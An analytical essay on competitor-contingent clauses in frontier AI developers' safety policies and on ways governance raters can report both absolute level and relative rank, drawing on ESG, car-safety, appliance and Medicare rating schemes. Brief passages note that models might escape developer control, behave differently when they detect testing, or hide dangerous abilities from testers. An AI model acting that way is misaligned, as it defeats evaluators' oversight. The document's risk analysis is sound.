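Suppose four developers, W, X, Y and Z, have equally capable models. W's safeguards stop 30 of every 100 attempts at serious misuse, X's stop 70, Y's stop 75 and Z's stop 80. Adequate protection would stop at least 70.

1. W releases its model with its weak safeguards.
2. X has terms like Google's. It reasons that anyone it turns away can use W's model, so looser safeguards would add little risk, and it drops to 50.
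3. Y has terms like OpenAI's. It confirms what W did, announces a change and drops to 55, which is still well above W.
4. Z has promised to match its rivals only if all of them are careful. W is not, so the promise lapses and Z drops to 60.

The average falls from 64 to 49, and no developer now provides adequate protection, though none has broken its policy. The developers are in the same order, so their ranks and percentiles have not changed.

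Suppose that W then improves to 70. Y has promised to stay more protective than W, so Y should improve again if it thinks the promise still applies. X and Z have made no such promise, and each can now cite the other to defend its own score. A developer that enters the market later can compare itself with companies that score 50 and 60.

Reasoning about marginal risk can be correct for each company and still produce a bad result for all of them. Suppose a single weakly protected model creates a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and each additional one adds only 1 percentage point because most attackers could already use the first. With four weak models, the risk is 13 percent. Each developer can truthfully say that stronger safeguards on its own model would cut the risk by only 1 point. If all four strengthened their safeguards, nearly all of the risk would disappear.

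This argument from marginal risk holds only when an attacker can switch from one model to another. It does not apply to a model that escapes its developer's control, because a second escaped model is a new danger whatever the first one does. Google seems to recognise this difference, since it lets staff consider rivals' protections when assessing the release of models that people might misuse, but not models that can automate AI research, where loss of control is a main worry. Its comparison of security levels applies to both kinds of model.

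### Whether such clauses are justified

Developers defend these clauses as an answer to a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if all act but each loses by acting alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others pressed ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Google DeepMind (2025) used the same term for protecting model weights, since one company's security does society little good if thieves can steal a similar model elsewhere. Another argument is honesty, since a company that would relax its safeguards under pressure anyway does better to state the conditions beforehand than to make a promise it will break.

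The clauses would do less harm if developers had a common minimum to fall back on. They could discuss one in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers set up to work on safety together. Anthropic says it will promote its recommendations through industry groups, among other channels, but it thinks outside bodies with authority over every relevant developer should ultimately judge whether each developer's case for safety is adequate.

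Critics think the clauses help cause the race they describe. When OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it and quoted Tegmark. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk relative to competitors could together weaken their standards over time. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat from pause pledges has "undermined safety frameworks across the board" and recommended that Anthropic reverse its change. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a question of trust and examines how far Anthropic broke its promises. Readers who relied on the 2023 version of the policy have some reason to trust the 2026 version less.

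The two sides disagree mainly about whom developers copy. If developers compare themselves with their most careful rival, a company that stays careful raises the standard for the others, as a hospital that cut its costs would under Shleifer's rule. If they compare themselves with the least careful, that company changes little and loses market share. Anthropic's plan assumes some of both, since it relies on "example-setting" to spread its recommendations but also prepares for the possibility that others won't follow.

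Developers sometimes hold back alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes pausing internal training and delaying models such as GPT-6.1 Astra to meet the company's own safety standards. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face breach, in response to its own failure and possibly to public alarm, and it has not promised to do the same when a rival is about to overtake it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the US and China, stop together under terms that others can verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that no company has committed to move first, and that nobody has defined what would trigger a pause or end it.

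Each company also judges its competitors' safeguards itself, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. Public ratings could help, because an outside rater has less interest than a competitor in finding a company careless. But a company that wants to relax its own safeguards could equally cite a rival's F as an excuse.

### The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" model

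The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, also lets a company justify less work by comparing its model with another. The Code's exemption applies only when the other model's risks are acceptable, whereas a competitor-contingent clause takes effect when the other model is dangerous.

Under an appendix to the Code, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks. The developer first needs a safe reference model, which must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment process. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and protections to judge it, and must have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

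The developer then compares the two models. It must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the old one's, and the developer must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. A developer that meets these conditions can skip some work, including independent outside evaluation of that risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to meet the company's legal duties, adds that OpenAI will not consider its six-monthly update of a model's safety report necessary if the model is similarly safe or safer.

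The rule on how much a developer must know about the model it uses for comparison does most to prevent a race to the bottom. Under the Code, a developer counts as knowing enough about its own models, but to use a rival's model it needs access to everything required to judge the risk, including the weights. A company will rarely have that access to a closed model, so it will mostly compare a new model with one of its own. It could in principle use a competitor's openly released model, but a carelessly developed one should fail the requirement that its risks be acceptable.

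The exemption still has weak points. Models that were on sale before July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the Code's full assessment. A benchmark may also miss a new danger, particularly if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of testing. The developer makes the first judgement, although the EU's AI Office can question it.

The rest of the Code sets mostly absolute requirements, but one standard changes over time. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk for each danger, including at least one that their model has not reached, and decide in advance which risks they will accept. They also commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which METR (2025) interprets as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. If one developer finds a better safeguard, the others should therefore have to do more, though not much more in areas where nobody has a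 good method.

The law may already have influenced how companies write about rivals. In its framework for California and the EU, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring them down, and it makes no exception for cases where a competitor's safeguards are weaker. That exception appears only in its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise handles its duties under SB 53 in separate documents. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so companies have good reason to leave conditions that a court would struggle to interpret out of the legal version. A rater who scores only one of the two documents could therefore miss the firmer promise or the exception.

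## Ways to report both level and position

A rater can report both how good a company's governance is and how it compares with its rivals'. Raters of investments, cars, household appliances and health insurance have tried several ways of doing this. Most of these methods require the rater to make a judgement that a pure ranking doesn't need, such as what counts as good enough.

### A threshold score next to a rank

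Besides the Governance QualityScore, ISS STOXX sells the Corporate Rating, which covers environmental and social matters as well as governance. According to ISS STOXX's *Corporate Rating Methodology & Research Process* (2026), analysts assess about 100 indicators for each company and combine them into an absolute grade from 1.00 (D−) to 4.00 (A+). The firm then converts this grade into two other numbers.

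The decile rank shows the company's position, from 1 (best) to 10, among companies in the same industry. The ESG Performance Score runs from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 means the company has just reached the threshold ISS STOXX sets for its industry. The threshold is a C+ in most industries, a B− in the riskiest and a C in the least risky. *Corporate Rating*, ISS STOXX's short summary of the method, gives oil and gas as an example of a riskier industry and educational services as an example of a less risky one.

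The firm's conversion table implies this calculation for a company below the threshold:

score = 50 × (grade − 1) ÷ (threshold − 1)

For a company at or above the threshold, it is:

score = 50 + 50 × (grade − threshold) ÷ (4 − threshold)

A company with a grade of 2.40 would therefore score differently depending on its industry:

| Industry threshold | Score for a grade of 2.40 | Meets the threshold? |
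|---|---|---|
| C (2.00) | 60 | Yes |
| C+ (2.25) | 54 | Yes |
| B− (2.50) | 47 | No |

Reporting both a score and a decile lets readers distinguish companies that a ranking alone would treat as equal. Of two companies in the 1st decile, one with a score of 40 is among the best in a weak industry, while one with a score of 80 is also good by the rating firm's own standard. Raising an industry's threshold as its risks grow would also lower the scores of companies that had not improved. Ranks and ordinary absolute scores do not adjust for growing risks in this way.

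ISS STOXX also publishes a Transparency Level, the share of the rating's weight for which it found any information. Because ISS STOXX gives a D− on any indicator without relevant information, the Transparency Level helps readers judge whether a low grade reflects poor practice or poor disclosure. AI governance raters, who rely heavily on company documents, could easily publish the same measure.

The main difficulty is choosing the threshold. ISS STOXX bases it on its own assessment of each industry's risks and impacts, and the usual threshold, C+, is in the band the firm labels "Medium". Meeting it doesn't necessarily mean a company's practices are adequate. Readers who don't know the scale could also mistake 50 for the industry average.

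The Future of Life Institute could apply the same formula to its AI Safety Index, which uses a scale from 0 to 4.3, but the result would depend almost entirely on where it set the threshold.

| Company | Rank | Average grade | Score if a B (3.0) is the threshold | Score if a C (2.0) is the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st of 9 | 2.66 | 44 | 64 |
| OpenAI | 2nd of 9 | 2.28 | 38 | 56 |
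| Google DeepMind | 3rd of 9 | 2.01 | 34 | 50 |
| Meta | 4th of 9 | 1.32 | 22 | 33 |

No company passes if the passing grade is a B, while three pass if it is a C, including Google DeepMind by a hundredth of a point. The institute's reviewers could hardly agree on a passing grade without arguing about how much safety is enough, but readers would benefit from seeing that argument.

When a rater publishes two numbers, people may read only one. Investors largely ignored the detailed scores that Morningstar published next to its sustainability globes. A rater who cares about the level should therefore make it the headline rating and report the rank as a supporting detail.

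### A floor inside a relative scale

A rater can also keep a relative scale but withhold its top grade from any company that fails an absolute test. To get MSCI's top grade, AAA, a company must meet a minimum standard of governance and have no direct involvement in a current controversy rated Very Severe, the worst category. MSCI's March 2026 definitions give no number for the governance minimum, so readers can't tell how demanding it is.

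The controversy test is easier to interpret because MSCI publishes a coloured flag for each company. A red flag means direct involvement in an ongoing Very Severe case, which rules out an AAA. A company implicated only indirectly through a business partner, or that has settled some of the concerns, gets an orange flag at worst for that case and can still have an AAA.

The floor affects only the top grade. MSCI groups AAA and AA companies together as "ESG Leaders", so a company that missed the floor and got an AA instead would still be a leader, and an investor who buys every leader would still buy it.

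A floor could be more useful in an AI rating, where a single weak area may matter more than the average. Suppose the Future of Life Institute capped each company's overall grade at its grade for existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. These grades would express the reviewers' alarm much better than a C+ does. But Meta and Mistral would get the same grade, although Meta's average is four times as high, and companies would have less reason to improve in the other five domains. A milder floor, such as a maximum grade of C for any company with no credible plan for existential safety, would keep more of the ranking.

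### Scoring old evidence on the new scale

When a rater changes its scale, readers need to know how much of the change in each company's score comes from the new scale. The most direct way to find out is to score last year's evidence again with this year's rubric. Suppose a company had 50 points last year and has 42 this year. If its old evidence earns 38 on the new rubric, the new scale lowered its score by 12 points and the company's own changes raised it by 4.

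MSCI did something similar before it introduced version 5.0 of its ratings model in March 2026. MSCI (2025) promised clients five to six months of simulated ratings for every company it covers before the switch. It then moved all companies to the new model on one day, which avoided a long period in which companies were rated on different models.

MSCI expected 37 percent of companies to change letter rating. It attributed about 26 percentage points of this to the new model and 11 to new data that would have changed ratings anyway, so about seven in ten of the changes would have been unrelated to anything the companies had recently done. Most changes were small, since about 95 percent of companies stayed within one letter of their old rating.

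These figures describe the whole population, and MSCI told clients not to use the simulations to predict what would happen to individual companies. It also declined to discuss simulated ratings with the companies concerned. An investor whose holding fell from an A to a BBB in March 2026 therefore knows that the model is the more likely cause, but can't tell whether it caused that particular downgrade.

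SaferAI could rescore old evidence with fairly little work because it rates published documents, and old versions of a safety framework don't change. Stelling and colleagues already examined how revisions to some frameworks affected their scores on the same criteria, and found commitments that had become weaker without a clear explanation. SaferAI's own 2024 ratings are a less reliable comparison because they covered different documents, which can change a score even if the method stays fixed.

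Rescoring is harder when a new rubric asks about things that nobody recorded before. If a rater adds an indicator on how a company protects its model weights, a blank in last year's file may mean that the company did nothing or that the rater never asked. A new review panel may also grade more strictly than the last one, which is hard to tell from the published scores. The Future of Life Institute could test for this by giving this year's reviewers last year's evidence on two or three companies, with the dates removed, and comparing the grades, though this would take more of the reviewers' time.

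### Linking two scales through shared indicators

A rater who cannot rescore everything can keep a core set of indicators with the same wording and use them to connect the old scale to the new one. Testing organisations do this with "anchor" questions that appear in two versions of an exam.

Suppose a rating covers three companies, P, Q and R, in two different years. It has 100 equally weighted indicators each year, and 20 of them are the same in both years.

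| Company | Year 1: all indicators | Year 1: shared indicators | Year 2: all indicators | Year 2: shared indicators | Year 2 score on the year 1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 75% | 55% | 80% | 75% |
| Q | 50% | 50% | 41% | 65% | 61% |
| R | 30% | 25% | 24% | 35% | 44% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

1. On the 20 shared indicators, the average rose from 50 to 60 percent, so the companies improved by 10 points on questions that did not change.
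2. If they improved by as much on everything the old rubric measured, their average on the old scale would now be 50 + 10 = 60 percent.
3. Their actual average on the new scale is 40 percent, so the new scale is about 20 points harder.
4. Adding 20 points to each new score converts it to the old scale.

The published scores would show all three companies getting worse, with P falling by 15 points. After linking, all three improve, and P gains 5 points.

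The result depends heavily on step 2. Companies may improve most on the indicators they already know about, or on those that a new law has made compulsory. If the real improvement across the old rubric was only 2 points, the right correction would be 12 points instead of 20, and P would have got worse. Adding the same number to every score also assumes that the new rubric is equally hard for every company, but it may suit some better than others.

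The link also needs enough shared indicators. The Foundation Model Transparency Index kept only nine unchanged between 2024 and 2025. If one of the nine companies in both editions gained or lost a single point on those indicators, the shared average would move by 1.2 percentage points, which would also change the estimate of how much harder the scale had become. A rater that expects to revise its rubric often could keep perhaps a third of its indicators permanently, chosen to cover every topic, though some of them will become outdated.

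### Rebasing on a schedule

Some raters announce in advance that their standards will rise. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars for European buyers, gives each car up to five stars and dates every rating. It revises its tests every few years according to published plans, so a car has to do much more to earn five stars in 2025 than it did in 2010.

The Fiat Punto shows how much a rating scale can change. It earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, although the car had changed little. The two ratings used different scales, and buyers could tell from the dates not to compare them directly.

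However, dating the scores does not show whether a score fell because the tests became harder or because the product became worse. Renault's electric Zoe also fell from five stars in 2013 to none in 2021. The tests had become harder, but Renault had also replaced a side airbag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest. Euro NCAP pointed out the airbag change in its results, which gave buyers more information than the stars alone.

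The EU's energy label for appliances shows what happens when a scale is rebased too late. The original grades ran from A to G. As more appliances reached the top grade, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++, until an appliance graded A could be among the least efficient on sale. In March 2021 the EU returned to a scale from A to G for fridges, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions, and a fridge could move from A+++ to C with no change in its electricity use.

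Regulators set the new boundaries so that hardly any product would qualify for an A at first, which left manufacturers room to improve. The law also requires the European Commission to review a label once 30 percent of the units sold are in class A, or 50 percent are in A and B. For a few months before the change, manufacturers supplied both labels with each product so that shops could switch quickly.

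MSCI has rebased a scale without such a trigger. Its fund ratings used to include an adjustment rewarding funds that held companies with improving ratings. By December 2022, about 73 percent of funds received a positive adjustment. MSCI (2023) reasoned that improvement had become "the status quo", so a fund should have to do more to earn an AA or AAA. It removed the adjustment and expected more downgrades than upgrades.

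Among the AI ratings, the transparency index is the most likely to need rebasing soon, because its top score was 95 out of 100 in 2025. Scores on the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings are still well below the maximum, but the level of practice needed for safety may rise faster than any timetable for rebasing them. Rebasing when danger increases would suit them better than rebasing when scores crowd near the top. For example, a rater could promise to review its grade boundaries whenever a developer reports that a model has crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds.

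### A cap on how fast the baseline moves

Companies dislike a relative rating that can change abruptly for reasons outside their control, particularly when money depends on it. Medicare Advantage is private health insurance that the US government pays for, mainly for people aged 65 and over. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) rates the plans from one to five stars, and a plan needs at least four to receive a bonus.

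For each measure, such as the share of members who had a cancer screening, CMS sets "cut points" that a plan must reach to earn two, three, four or five stars. For most measures, it calculates them from the current year's results using an algorithm that groups similar scores and puts the boundaries where the gaps between groups are largest. The stars are therefore partly relative, and a plan can lose one because others improved.

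In the ratings issued since October 2022, CMS has limited how far most cut points can move in a year. The limit is 5 percentage points for measures on a 0–100 scale, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The cap applies in both directions, according to CMS's *2025 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings*, so it also keeps cut points from falling quickly when plans get worse.

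A cap only delays a change. Suppose the four-star cut point is 60 percent and the algorithm would raise it to 80. If the cap limits the rise to five points a year, the cut point goes to 65, 70, 75 and then 80. A plan that stays at 72 percent keeps its four stars for two years and loses them in the third, because of improvements its rivals made years earlier.

The cap did not prevent a large jump in 2023. CMS had begun removing extreme scores before running its algorithm. *The Stars Have Re-Aligned Again*, an article in the managed care journal AJMC, explains that most outliers are at the low end, so removing them raised the lower cut points most. Many two-star and three-star cut points rose by 10 points or more. The 5-point cap allowed this because CMS had first recalculated the previous year's cut points without the outliers, then applied the cap to those figures. Insurers sued, and in June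 2024 a federal judge agreed with one of them, SCAN Health Plan, that CMS should have started from the cut points it had published. The agency then recalculated the ratings.

*A Cut Above the Rest* (Winters and Tritt, 2024), an analysis for the actuarial consultancy Wakely, found that the 2025 cut points were the highest in the programme's history, and attributed this to the removal of outliers, the cap and changes in the plans' performance. *Medicare Advantage star ratings decline*, from Becker's, reported that the average rating fell from 4.07 stars to 3.92 and the number of five-star plans from 38 to seven. A year later, *Pointing the Way* (Winters and Tritt, 2025) again named improving quality as one of the forces pushing up the cut points, so a fall in ratings did not necessarily mean that plans had become worse.

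A cap on cut points also doesn't prevent changes to the list of measures. Reed Smith's *CMS makes structural changes to Star Ratings system for Medicare Advantage*, a law firm's summary, reports that CMS is dropping thirteen measures. CMS acknowledged that this may lower ratings, because plans do very well on many of those measures and will no longer get credit for them.

A cap would suit the AIQ Score, whose mean of 100 could move sharply while AIQA Global has few clients. The firm could promise, for example, that renorming will never lower an unchanged company's score by more than three points a year. Capping the requirement in the same way would be a mistake. If new models required 20 more points of protection within a few months, a limit of 5 points a year would leave the rating out of date for four years.

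### A reference group from outside the industry

A rater can avoid a weak peer group by comparing AI developers with companies in other industries. SaferAI does this in part, since Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from older high-risk industries.

Some of the lowest scores are for practices that are routine in other industries. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk is 0 percent, and seven of the twelve companies score 0 percent on internal audit. A ranking of AI companies alone would not show how unusual this is, because most of them lack the same practices.

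One objection is that the older industries built their practices on a long record of accidents, which AI developers do not have. Aircraft regulators, for instance, expect a catastrophic system failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards such a number because they have decades of data on how often components fail. AI developers have no comparable data on the chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. All twelve companies score below 25 percent on defining the level of risk they will accept, perhaps partly because they lack such data.

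Stelling and colleagues accept that AI is different, but conclude the opposite about how strict the standard should be. Some AI harms could be global or irreversible, which may leave no chance to learn from accidents. Capabilities may also improve before safeguards exist, and a model might hide dangerous abilities from its testers. AI developers may therefore need to act earlier than an airline would.

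The objection is stronger for some criteria than for others. A company can appoint a risk officer or let internal auditors challenge its managers without accident data, but it needs some kind of data to show that the chance of a catastrophe is below a stated number. A rater could mark the criteria that need such data separately, so that readers can see how much of a low score comes from lacking methods that may not exist yet.

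SaferAI has borrowed criteria from these industries but hasn't scored any of their companies. Anthropic's 34 percent therefore doesn't show how far it is behind a typical bank or nuclear operator, which might not score 100 percent either. Scoring the published risk policies of a few such companies on the same 65 criteria would give the figure some context. Some criteria would need adapting, and companies with decades of regulation behind them would have had far more help writing their policies.

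### The EU's disclosure rule

The least demanding remedy is to require raters to explain what kind of score they publish. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/871* (2026), which applies from July 2, 2026, sets out what ESG rating providers must disclose.

For each product, a provider must explain what its rating categories mean, in both absolute and relative terms. If the values are relative, it must say what they are relative to, such as an industry, region or peer group, and describe the comparison. It must also name the version of any industry classification it uses, give the date it last changed its method, and describe what changed.

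The provider must make all of this public. It gives some details that matter for comparisons over time only to users of the ratings and the rated companies. These include the method's version number and how the provider assesses the effect of a revision on its ratings. A journalist who compares two years' scores may not see them.

Clarity AI's *ESG Rating Methodology* (2026) gives an idea of what such disclosure looks like. Clarity AI, a sustainability data firm, rates companies from 1 to 100 and states that both ends of the scale are relative to industry peers. It says it compares most quantitative indicators, such as emissions, with those of peers, but assesses policies and controversies "on their own merits". A company would therefore get the same credit for a policy whether 9 percent or 90 percent of its peers had one.

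Regulation (EU) 2024/3005, the rule's parent law, determines which AI governance ratings the rule covers. It defines an ESG rating broadly, as an opinion or score on a company's environmental, social or governance characteristics that uses an established method and a defined ranking system. The provider doesn't have to call it an ESG rating. The law covers providers outside the EU mainly when they supply ratings under contract to clients in the EU, and it exempts private ratings that nobody intends to publish or distribute.

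| Rating | Probably covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI's ESG Ratings | Yes | MSCI sells them to investors in the EU |
| ISS STOXX's Corporate Rating and Governance QualityScore | Yes | Both score governance, and ISS STOXX sells them to investors |
| AIQ Score | Sometimes | "Shadow" ratings sold to EU investors could count, but a private score for a client would not |
| AI Safety Index | Probably not | An American nonprofit publishes it free of charge |
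| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Probably not | American academics publish it free of charge, and it measures disclosure |
| SaferAI ratings | Unclear | SaferAI is based in France, but it is a nonprofit and scores safety policies, not governance as investors usually understand it |

The most informative ratings about AI are therefore the least likely to fall under the rule. This matters less because the nonprofits and academics already publish their methods in detail. They could still add a sentence next to each score stating whether it is absolute and what level they would consider adequate.

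More basically, a provider can comply fully with the rule by explaining that its scores are relative to an industry, and readers will still not know whether that industry is any good. The explanation is also likely to be in a methodology document, while most people see only the letter grade in a company's annual report or a headline.

### Questions to ask about a rating

1. **Would the score change if every company improved by the same amount?** If not, it shows only position, and the reader needs another source for the level.
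2. **Which companies are in the comparison, and who is missing?** A company can look good because the rater added weak rivals or left out strong ones.
3. **What score would the rater consider adequate for the risk?** Without an answer, even an absolute score cannot show that a company is safe enough.
4. **Which version of the scale does the score use?** A reader can compare two years only if the scale stayed the same or the rater has rescored or linked the results.
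5. **What evidence did the rater have?** A low score may reflect missing documents, and a high one may reflect promises that the company has not kept.
6. **How large is the gap to the next company or grade?** If one reviewer's judgement could reverse the order, the companies are effectively tied.
7. **Have the company's models become more dangerous since the rater collected the evidence?** If so, a score that was good enough then may not be good enough now.
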